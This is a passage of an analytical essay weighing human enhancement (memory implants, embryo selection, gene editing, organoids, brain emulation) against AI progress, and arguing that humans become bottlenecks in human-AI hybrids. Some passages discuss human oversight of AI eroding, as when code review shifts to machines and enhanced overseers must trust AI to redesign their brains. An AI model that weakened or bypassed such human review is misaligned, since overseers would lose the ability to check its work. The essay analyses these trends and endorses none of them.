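The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each half of the brain, helps turn experiences into lasting memories. Signals pass through it from a region called CA3 to one called CA1, and a memory prosthesis imitates that step. Electrodes record from both regions while a patient does a memory task. Researchers then fit a mathematical model that predicts which CA1 activity normally follows a given pattern in CA3. The next time the patient sees something to remember, the device records CA3 activity, uses the model to predict the matching CA1 pattern, and delivers that pattern to CA1 as small electrical pulses. Engineers call this closed-loop stimulation because the pulses depend on what the brain is doing at that moment.

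Hampson and colleagues published the first human trial in 2018. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the eight patients' scores rose by about 35 per cent on a task in which they saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. It adds that the effect has not yet been shown to hold in larger groups or on other tasks. Simpler devices that stimulate the hippocampus at a fixed high frequency, whatever the brain is doing, have often made memory worse.

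The same group later tried to strengthen memories of particular kinds of thing. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024), Roeder, She and colleagues worked with 14 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. For each patient, they calculated a fixed four-second pattern of pulses for each of five categories: animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. Patients looked at pictures while the equipment delivered the matching pattern, and later tried to recognise those pictures among new ones.

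Stimulation made a significant difference in 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and category. Improvements outnumbered declines by not quite two to one overall, and by more than four to one in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Nearly all the gains came from that group. Half of the 14 patients had intact memory, and there is almost no evidence from the trial that the device helped them.

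Animal studies give supporters of enhancement some reason to think that ordinary memory could be improved. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory*, an earlier paper from the same laboratories, cites work in which the closed-loop model restored and "even enhance[d]" memory processing in rodents, monkeys and humans. In people, though, the measured gains mostly restore impaired abilities, as with speech implants.

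A product for healthy people is probably well over ten years away. *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026) calls the current approaches "still largely exploratory", because scientists do not yet fully understand how human memory works. Roeder's patients had their electrodes only during hospital monitoring. A permanent device would have to last for years, pass trials in people with memory loss, and then prove useful enough to justify opening a healthy person's skull. If all that went well, a chemist might remember every paper she had read. That would help her think, since experts rely heavily on memory, but she would still have to work out what the papers implied.

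### Choosing embryos

Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, nearly all of them by a tiny amount. Researchers can estimate these effects from the DNA and test results of a great many people, then add them up into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from DNA alone. In embryo selection, a couple go through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo, and the couple choose the embryo with the highest score. Nobody edits the embryos' DNA, so the couple are choosing among children they might have had anyway.

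Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 7.5 points, compared with 15 for IQ scores in the population. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos gains 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, over choosing one at random. They expected selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

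The figure of 11.5 is close to a ceiling, because it requires a score that captures nearly all the inherited differences between siblings. With a real score, the expected gain from ten embryos is roughly

gain = 1.54 × 0.71 × *r* × 15 points,

where *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ, and 0.71 allows for the fact that siblings' scores vary less than strangers' do. According to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, the best scores explain up to 11 per cent of the variation in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. That makes *r* about 0.33 and the gain about 5.4 points. However, about half of the predictive power in that study came from differences between families. A family's genes go along with its income, schools and habits, and a couple's embryos would all share those. If the correlation within families is half as large, the gain falls to a little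 under three points.

Published estimates fall in the same range. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives about 6 points for the best of ten embryos, as a deliberate upper bound for predictors of this kind. The gain would rise in proportion to the accuracy of the scores. At least one developer claims a correlation within families of about 0.45, after correcting for errors in the IQ tests, which would mean about seven points. Adding more embryos has diminishing returns, since the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten.

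These are averages, and individual families can easily be disappointed. Karavani's team tested the method on height, which is easier to predict than IQ, in 28 real families with adult children. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the sibling with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five.

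UC Davis quotes a Wall Street Journal report of August 2025 that parents, many of them in the technology industry, were already paying up to $50,000 for embryo tests that were promised to include IQ screening. Professional societies have warned that such screening is not ready for clinical use, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. For anyone hoping to keep pace with AI, the bigger difficulty is how long children take to grow up. If a couple choose an embryo in late 2026, the child will be 20 in 2047. Her IQ may be three to seven points higher than it would have been without screening, but she will still need several years of training before she can contribute to research.

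### Stronger genetic methods

Repeated selection could produce much larger changes. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would score a set of embryos, take stem cells from the best, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine them into a new set of embryos. It could repeat this many times before anyone became pregnant, and each round would be equivalent to a generation of selective breeding. *Iterated embryo selection* traces the idea to a 2009 proposal by Shulman. Shulman and Bostrom thought the method might fit many generations into a few years or less. The main obstacle is that nobody can yet reliably make human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

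Benson-Tilsen considers this family of methods the one "that will work". He calculates the gain if a laboratory could produce a cell whose polygenic score for IQ was ten standard deviations above average. A score that explains about a ninth of the variation in IQ has a correlation of about a third with it, so a ten-deviation rise in the score would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

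The arithmetic is correct, but two of its assumptions are questionable. If half of the score's predictive power reflects differences between families, the gain falls from 50 points to about 25. The calculation also extends a pattern found in ordinary people to genomes far outside the observed range, where variants might interact in ways that the score doesn't capture. Even a 25-point gain would make an average person score higher than about 95 per cent of the population. Benson-Tilsen wants even more: many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level he puts at one person in a trillion, because he believes that nobody now alive can solve the problems that safe AI raises.

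He says the main technical problem is the cell's epigenomic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. A cell with an excellent genome but the wrong marks will not develop into a healthy baby. Nobody knows how to correct the marks reliably, so the 20 years of growing up could begin only after researchers had solved this problem.

Editing the genes of adults would avoid that wait. A clinic would deliver gene-editing molecules to the brain cells of people who were already trained and could start work immediately. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper estimate of the gain is two or three standard deviations (30 to 45 IQ points), but he doubts that adult editing would achieve this. Many relevant genes act during childhood and are inactive afterwards, many cells would never receive the edits, and the editing molecules can damage DNA.

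### Adding tissue and wiring

If intelligence depends partly on how many neurons a brain has, adding more might increase it. Biologists can grow stem cells into organoids, small clumps of tissue that resemble parts of the brain. Benson-Tilsen discusses growing more than 100 million neurons in a laboratory and implanting them in a person's head. Surgeons have tried smaller transplants to treat brain damage, and there is some evidence that human organoids can form working connections in mouse brains. These experiments don't show that extra tissue would make a healthy person more intelligent.

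A hundred million neurons is also only about a thousandth of what a human brain already contains. For a transplant of that size to be useful, the new cells would have to contribute more than their share of the total, which would depend on where they connected. In the discussion under Benson-Tilsen's survey, a reader who had spent years on the subject before turning to AI alignment warned that wiring new neurons correctly into an adult brain is very difficult. Even when injured people regrow connections naturally, the result is sometimes worse than the injury. The reader concluded that misconnected neurons are a bigger problem than too few neurons.

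Human intelligence may be limited by the brain's wiring rather than its number of cells. White matter, the bundles of long fibres that link distant regions, makes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. Benson-Tilsen suggests that fast long-distance communication within the brain matters a great deal for intelligence, and that metal wires or optical fibres could carry the signals better than nerve fibres. Surgeons would place electrodes in several regions and connect those regions. He guesses that a major effect would need more than a million connections. Present implants have fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes tend to kill more neurons than they record from.

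The same technique could in principle link a person's brain to tissue kept outside the skull, where there is more room. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, modelled a race between AI and people with such additions. In the model, a natural brain has a fixed capacity and an organoid adds to it, while AI capacity starts below the human level and grows exponentially. Kitamura concluded that machine implants alone would eventually be inadequate, because a person can only authentically agree to what her own brain has processed. Organoids would raise this limit because they would count as part of her brain.

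The conclusion follows from the assumptions, which include organoids that can grow without any upper limit. By the same equations, if AI capacity doubled every year after reaching Φ, a person would need one extra brain's worth of tissue after a year, three after two years and 31 after five. Kitamura's paper doesn't measure how quickly anyone could grow, feed and connect such tissue. Any date for this route is a guess because there is no human gain to extrapolate from, but two decades would be quick.

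### Whole brain emulation

Emulation offers the largest gain, because a mind running on a computer would not have the physical limits of a brain. Its operators could give it more memory, run it faster or copy it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which gives the right outputs through different internal processes. A language model trained on a woman's diary could imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood event that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

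Building one involves three kinds of work.

1. Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living brain, to learn how the cells behave.
2. They preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices and trace every neuron and connection. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
3. They build a computer model that fits both sets of data, connect it to a real or simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

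The second step has improved greatly. The first complete connectome, of the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron, largely because AI software now does most of the tracing. Researchers have completed the connectomes of several adult fruit flies. The largest dense reconstruction in mice covers a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. In humans, researchers have imaged a similar volume, less than a millionth of the brain, and have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in it.

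At $100 a neuron, mapping one human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, and human neurons are harder to trace than those of a fish. The images would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives, or two zettabytes. These numbers may well fall, since Zanichelli and colleagues see no fundamental limit on mapping. Dead tissue can be stored, so a laboratory can take as long as it needs to image it.

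Researchers have not recorded the activity of more than 90 per cent of any living animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. In mice they can record about a million neurons, or 1 per cent of the brain, and in people they can record only from tiny areas during medical treatment. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent whole-brain recording in mammals for the foreseeable future. They therefore recommend studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then using that knowledge to infer what nobody can measure in larger animals.

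It isn't clear that this will work. Researchers published the worm's original wiring diagram in 1986, and 40 years later the best models reproduce only some of its behaviours. Most leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Benson-Tilsen adds that thinking also requires slow events in neurons, lasting more than about five seconds, which scientists understand much less well than the fast ones. Computing power is a smaller worry. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a real-time model of a mouse brain would need about as many calculations per second as a single modern chip can perform, but several times the chip's memory.

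According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote the field's first roadmap in 2008, estimated roughly even odds of whole brain emulation by 2064. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's survey cited a more hopeful 48 per cent by 2039 from the prediction market Manifold. There is good reason to discount that figure, as the discussion noted, because people who bet on such markets have little incentive to tie up their stakes for more than a year. Zanichelli estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, so more money might shorten the wait considerably. These forecasts don't address whether an emulation would be the same person as the one whose brain was sliced to make it.

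### Two growth rates

These dates have to be compared with how fast AI is improving. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a "time horizon". It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds 50% of the time. A system with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

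The horizon has been growing exponentially. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates are a little slower. In May, the UK AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months, using the stricter standard of an 80 per cent success rate, and in June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported a doubling "roughly every four months".

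The best-known trend in neuroscience comes from Stevenson and Kording, who found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, the number grows by a factor of about 1.3 in three years, while a quantity that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 512.

The comparison doesn't mean that AI is improving 400 times as fast as brain technology, because the two trends are measured in different units. A system with twice the horizon is not twice as intelligent, and doubling the number of neurons an implant records may bring its user no further benefit. Neither trend has to continue. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the strongest model it had tested by May 2026 had already reached that level. Another nine doublings would take the horizon from 16 hours to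 about four years of full-time work, on tasks that nobody has yet assembled. It would be unreasonable to extend the trend over the 20 years that a selected embryo needs to grow up, since that would give 60 doublings, an increase by a factor of about a billion billion.

The seven-year figure for neuroscience may also be out of date. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the effective data rate of neural recordings, which depends on the number of neurons and how often researchers sample them, has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. But most of the increase comes from using microscopes to record glowing neurons in fish and mice, a technique that is much harder to use in people. The number of neurons recorded with electrodes, which existing human implants use, rose from a few hundred to several thousand, doubling about every four or five years.

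AI would advance much faster even on the pair of estimates most favourable to enhancement. At the slower, seven-month doubling time, AI horizons would grow about 35-fold in three years, while recording capacity would roughly double on the newer estimate. If the number of implant connections doubled every seven years, the hundredfold increase that Benson-Tilsen wants for wiring brain regions together would take about 46 years.

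Genetic selection has no useful growth rate to compare, because better genetic scores and cheaper IVF would not make a child grow up any sooner. The approach can therefore help only if very capable AI is decades away or if people delay it.

### Slowing AI down so that people can catch up

Some supporters of enhancement propose delaying AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have worked on AI risk for many years, argued for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. They saw human intelligence augmentation as a promising use of the time, because people much cleverer than today's researchers might work out how to align a superintelligence. AI development could then resume.

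This is a more defensible plan than racing the machines, because enhanced people would only have to solve the alignment problem before anyone builds a superintelligence, not match one. A few thousand exceptional researchers might be enough. Benson-Tilsen shares this hope and thinks there is probably time for a generation to grow up. He also argues that delaying AI helps only if people have some way out of the danger when the delay ends, which enhancement might provide. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he said he believed amplifying human intelligence would reduce the existential risk from AI, but he invited counterarguments. He later wrote a companion piece on how amplification could do harm.

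Other people who take the idea seriously doubt the timing. The reader who warned about misconnected neurons thought that germline engineering, which changes inherited genes, "could do a lot" given several generations, but that there was nowhere near enough time for even one. Another suggested starting small, because if the average IQ rose by two standard deviations, many more people could work on the next improvement, and the gains might compound. Someone replied that this would be slow, since even an adult who became much more intelligent overnight would need perhaps ten years to master a new field.

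A halt would probably have to last 25 to 40 years to allow time for genetic enhancement. Scientists would first need to solve the epigenomic problem and show that the method was safe, and then the children would have to grow up and learn enough to do original research. Governments would have to keep the halt in force through many elections and changes of leader, while better computers and algorithms made cheating easier. Methods that work on adults would shorten the wait, but nobody has shown that any of them can produce a large gain.

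The slowdowns that AI companies discussed in 2026 were much shorter than human enhancement would need. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. OpenAI had announced in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and in September it paused work on its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. A slowdown of a year or two could give people very valuable time to test and secure AI systems, but it would barely help an enhancement programme that takes decades.

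The longer proposal also has an internal tension, because a world that could stop AI for 30 years would already have shown that ordinary people can control the technology, at least while it is no more capable than they are. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a halt is easier to maintain for one generation than forever, and that enhanced researchers would allow people to end it. That seems right, but it makes the plan depend mostly on politics. Once the halt ended, the enhanced researchers would fall behind AI like everyone else, so their solution to alignment would have to work.

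### Letting AI speed up the neuroscience

Other supporters argue instead that if AI systems can soon do years of research in months, people should use them to develop better implants, genetic methods and emulations, and that today's timetables would then be far too long. One reader was surprised that Benson-Tilsen's list didn't include having an advanced near-future AI system solve the whole problem.

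Connectomics provides the best evidence for this view. AI software has helped cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron by a factor of about 165 since the worm was mapped. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest methods make at most a tenth as many of certain key errors as earlier ones, which makes it affordable to check every neuron in a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain. AI-based compression can also shrink the image files by a factor of up to 128. If AI systems began to design experiments as well as analyse them, they might ease other bottlenecks too.

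Faster analysis would not shorten every step. It can't make a patient recover from surgery sooner, or show in a month that an implant is safe for ten years. It can speed up the tracing of neurons in dead tissue as far as computers allow, but a living brain can still tolerate only so many electrodes and so much light. AI would therefore speed up the routes unevenly. It could help most with emulation, where much of the work is imaging and computation, and least with embryo selection. Benson-Tilsen also sees the greatest danger from partial success in emulation, because engineers could learn how to build more powerful AI from a working but half-understood model of the brain before anyone could use it to copy a person.

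AI systems that could do decades of neuroscience in a few years would probably be far ahead of humans in many other fields by the time the results reached a clinic. People who mainly want to share in what AI discovers could accept that and wait. The lag is a harder problem for those who hope enhanced people will oversee AI systems, because they would have to trust those systems to redesign their overseers' brains.

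## The human part as a bottleneck

Even if there were no delays and a surgeon could connect someone to the best available AI system today, the AI would improve every few months while the person's brain would stay much the same. Many people who have thought hard about merging, including some of its keenest advocates, expect the brain either to limit the combined system or to become irrelevant to it. If they are right, merging will fail as a way to compete with AI, however well the surgery works.

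### De Garis and Kurzweil

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for coping with very capable AI and counts merging among the most promising for the medium term. It also reports a serious objection from Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains. He argued that merging would be pointless because a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI system. The paper attributes the same argument to Kurzweil.

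In *The Artilect War*, de Garis estimates that the brain processes 10¹⁶ bits per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 10,000 connections per neuron and at most 10 signals a second through each connection. He compares this with a hand-held computer that stores one bit on every atom and switches each atom in a quadrillionth of a second, for a total of about 10⁴⁰ bits per second. If someone merged with this computer, her neurons would do one part in 10²⁴ of the hybrid's processing. De Garis expected storage on single atoms by about 2020, and nobody sells such a computer today, but the argument also holds for much weaker machines. If the machine part were only a thousand times as powerful as the brain, the brain would still supply only about a tenth of 1 per cent of the processing.

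The physicist Stephen Hawking had recommended both genetic engineering and direct connections between brains and computers. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) dismissed genetic engineering as far too slow but supported the connections, which he proposed making with microscopic robots that would communicate wirelessly with neurons and add trillions of new links. But he thought that even this would keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until about the middle of this century. His reason, which he credited to Moravec, was that a hybrid brain would end up "99.999…% nonbiological", with a biological portion that was "pretty trivial".

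The two men agree about the proportions but draw different lessons from them. In *We Are Becoming Cyborgs*, Kurzweil (2002) cheerfully predicted that people would become more nonbiological than biological. The shrinking biological share doesn't trouble him because he regards machine intelligence as descended from human intelligence. On his timeline, though, someone who hopes to compete while still thinking mostly with her own brain has only a couple of decades to do so.

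In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers expects that people will probably have to give up their biological core entirely, either piece by piece or by scanning, to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems in the long run. Even that might not be enough. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Moravec's view that uploaded minds would compete less well than AI systems native to computers, unless they turned themselves into something radically non-human. Warwick, the professor who has electrodes in his arm, has similar doubts.

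Still, the human part could have a large influence even if it did only a small share of the processing. A ship's captain decides where the ship goes but does almost none of the work of moving it. To show that the human part would be useless in a competition, critics also need an argument about what that part does.

### The argument in premises

The fuller argument goes like this.

1. The machine part of a hybrid will go on improving, while the human part stays roughly as it is.
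2. Each piece of the hybrid's work either passes through the human part or bypasses it.
3. Work that passes through the human part can go no faster than that part allows, and beyond a certain point it will be no better for having gone there.
4. Work that bypasses the human part is work that the machine could have done without her.
5. Rivals are free to use machines with no human part.

It follows that a hybrid will either fall behind those rivals or keep up with them on the strength of the machine alone.

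The pseudonymous writer niplav argues in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that a person paired with an AI system would become the bottleneck once the system surpassed her at most of the job. Until then, the system would limit what the pair could do. She would slow the system partly because she thinks more slowly and partly because it would have to translate increasingly alien abstractions into human concepts before she could use them. The pair might well be more capable than any unaided human and still lose to an AI system working alone.

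Premise 3 matters most when time is limited, as in trading, software or war. It matters less to a committee drafting a constitution, which can wait a month for a wiser draft. When time is limited, even a modest difference in speed matters. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a system that thought only twice as fast as any human could, other things being equal, beat that person at intellectual tasks with a time limit.

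### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for premise 3. In 1967 Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the remaining part permits. If a machine takes over a share *p* of a job and does that share *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*).

Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours, and an AI system takes over nine of them (*p* = 0.9), working 100 times as fast as she does (*s* = 100). The system finishes its share in about five and a half minutes, but she still needs an hour for hers. The report therefore takes 1.09 hours, about 9.2 times as fast as when she worked alone. Even if the system were infinitely fast, her hour would limit the speed-up to 10. Kurzweil estimated that electronic circuits were 100 million times as fast as the signalling between neurons, and using that figure for *s* gives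 a speed-up of almost exactly 10.

Starting the next report while she finishes this one doesn't help, because each report still needs an hour of her time.

An implant could also speed up the analyst. The table compares the partnership without an implant, the partnership with an implant that doubles her speed, and a machine that does the whole job, assuming it can do her tenth of the work as quickly and as well as the rest.

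| Speed of the machine (human = 1) | Hybrid, ordinary person does a tenth | Hybrid, person twice as fast | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 16.9 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 19.6 | 1,000 |
| No limit | 10 | 20 | No limit |

The third column offers a real argument for enhancement. When the person is the slow part, speeding her up helps most, and with a very fast machine, doubling her speed nearly doubles the output of the pair. But the speeds in the last column still grow far beyond those of both hybrids. A hybrid can keep up only if the person does less and less of the job. To reach even half the speed of a machine that is 100 times as fast as a person, it would have to cut the human share from a tenth to about a hundredth. At 1,000 times, the share would have to fall to about a thousandth.

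The law doesn't measure quality. If her hour of work makes a mediocre report excellent, customers may gladly wait for it. The formula also treats *p* as fixed, though in practice people choose which parts of a job to keep.

### An advantage that runs out

Musk's case for implants runs into a related difficulty. Suppose an implant makes a person twice as fast or twice as clever at supervising AI systems. As niplav observes, her advantage is gone as soon as the systems become twice as fast or as clever. Larger advantages last longer, but not by much, because each doubling of AI ability halves what is left. A tenfold advantage lasts 3.3 doublings, or three years and four months if the relevant ability doubles once a year. She would then need another implant ten times as good. Implants could improve too, but to keep her level they would have to keep improving as fast as AI does.

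A good reply to this treats the implant as something that multiplies the person's own ability. A hybrid that was always twice as good as the AI system inside it would never lose its lead, because every improvement in AI would raise both. Supporters hope that merging, unlike a faster keyboard, will give people this kind of advantage. But this requires the person to contribute something whose value grows along with the machine's. If she contributes a fixed amount of work, her contribution shrinks relative to the machine's with every upgrade.

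### What happened in chess

People have already worked closely with machines that were overtaking them, without any surgery, and chess players have done so the longest. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer at the board. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

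In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and computers. Strong players paired with a machine beat the strongest machines playing alone, but two American amateurs running three computers at once won the tournament. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that they were skilled at coaching the machines to look deeply at the right positions, and that this good process let them beat opponents with more chess knowledge or more computing power.

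Chess programs kept improving until a person who overruled one was more likely to make the move worse than better. No single match marks the end of the human advantage, but by the late 2010s few strong players expected to add anything to the best programs at normal playing speeds. Humans may still add a little in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, but almost every game in the top events is now a draw. Human help remained useful for perhaps twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, and for far fewer after the first freestyle tournaments.

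Supporters of merging could fairly say that chess is the worst possible case for them. Its rules never change, every position is fully visible, and nobody has to decide what counts as winning. Human skill at weighing competing aims, or at noticing that the problem has changed, is therefore no help.

### Experiments with human-AI teams

A weaker partner can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. An article in The Conversation describes a hypothetical airport guard with a brain implant that scans thousands of faces. A criminal might fool the software with a tiny change in his appearance that would never fool the guard. Suppose the software is right 90 per cent of the time, the guard is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. At least one of them is then right 98 per cent of the time. The team benefits only if the guard can tell whether to trust herself or the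 software when they disagree. If she always trusts herself, the team is right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the software on its own.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's suggestion, so the team could benefit from a better suggestion only when that person recognised it as better.

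The same analysis also gives supporters some encouragement, because where people were better than the AI system, the combination tended to beat both. In an experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI system 73 and the team 90, probably because people who know a subject well can also tell when to take advice. Teams also did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, than on tasks that involved a decision, though the analysis covered far fewer creative tasks. The experiments date from 2020 to the middle of 2023, so the averages describe much weaker systems than today's, but the argument about bottlenecks depends on the pattern. If teams beat machines mainly on tasks where people are still better than machines, then every advance in AI removes some of those tasks.

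Trials in medicine since then mostly fit that pattern. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors written cases that called for treatment decisions. Doctors who could use the AI model GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only the usual references, but not measurably higher than GPT-4 alone. In an earlier trial on diagnosis, by largely the same researchers, access to the model hardly helped the doctors, although the model alone scored much better than they did.

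Members of the public benefited even less from the AI's ability. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, asked roughly 1,300 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong in a medical case. When the AI models were given the cases directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Users left out important details and often failed to pick the right suggestion from the several the model gave.

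Advocates of implants might cite this result as support, since much of the loss happened in the conversation between person and machine, and a closer connection could reduce it. An implant that supplied the missing symptoms would probably help. It is less clear that an implant would help someone choose between three plausible diagnoses, because that choice requires medical knowledge she lacks.

The largest medical trial looks much better for human-machine teams. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported on MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, software first rated the risk, then one radiologist read most of the scans and two read only the riskiest, guided by the software's marks. The second group's radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading.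 This shows that a well-designed division of labour can beat people working without software. Because the trial had no group in which software decided alone, it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software's results or only slowed the process.

### When output outruns the reviewers

These experiments mostly held the amount of work constant, but in a real organisation faster machines produce more work for people to deal with. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a colleague normally checks before they are added.

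The company nearly doubled its output in the tenth month. Developers produced about 12 per cent more when they started using AI, and the gain grew with practice. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. By the end, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so He and colleagues are cautious about the exact size of the effect. The researchers also consider the company an unusually favourable place to look for one.

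Code review didn't speed up in the same way. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Within months of the order, automated review covered more of the code than human review did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. As Amdahl's law would suggest, human review became the slow part once machines took over the writing. The company eased the bottleneck by moving review to machines too.

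It's hard to say how much the company lost by this. Developers had to undo or repair changes at the same rate as before, so careful human reading may have been adding less than everyone supposed. But that rate wouldn't reflect a design flaw that surfaces in three years, or the loss of colleagues who understand the program because they have read it.

Academic publishing may be heading the same way. In the position paper *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that a single author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He predicts that AI will eventually review most of the papers that AI writes. He advises reviewers to mostly stop judging the text, because they can no longer infer anything about the work from good prose. That would be one way to keep people in the process, by choosing better what they look at.

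For now, human reviewers find things that AI reviewers don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature group journals. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel had commented on, but made only 46.3 per cent of the human panel's specific criticisms. The AI reviewers also repeated one another much more than the human reviewers did. Replacing a whole human panel with AI reviewers would therefore reduce the variety of criticisms, but adding an AI reviewer to a human panel would increase it, since about 82 per cent of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct.

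The figure of 46.3 per cent is weaker evidence of human superiority than it looks. Two human reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism only 3.4 per cent of the time, so a second human panel would presumably also have missed much of what the first one said. Survey responses do, however, suggest that human and AI reviewers notice different things. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Of the authors and committee members who answered its survey, 53.9 per cent found the AI reviews useful, while 49.4 per cent thought the reviews had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught and only 14 per cent disagreed. Human help still adds to AI work in 2026, in this case because people notice different things, but that contribution may not always justify the extra time it takes.

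### Losing the unaided skill

Premise 1 assumes that the human part stays as it is, but there is some evidence that it gets worse. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced software that highlights suspicious growths during colonoscopies, and the doctors used it for only some patients. In examinations without the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

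A drop of six percentage points in so short a time would be alarming if the software caused it. The study was observational, and examinations at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so tired or hurried doctors may account for part of the fall. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. He and colleagues cite separate research suggesting that developers who rely heavily on AI can lose the ability to evaluate and debug code, the skill their colleagues need most when AI writes 90 per cent of the code.

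People often don't mind losing a skill to a tool, and few regret that calculators have made them worse at long division. If the tool is always available and always better, losing the skill doesn't make the person and tool less competitive together, unless the person's job is to catch the tool's mistakes. A permanent implant would give that person very few chances to practise without it.

### Setting aims without checking each step

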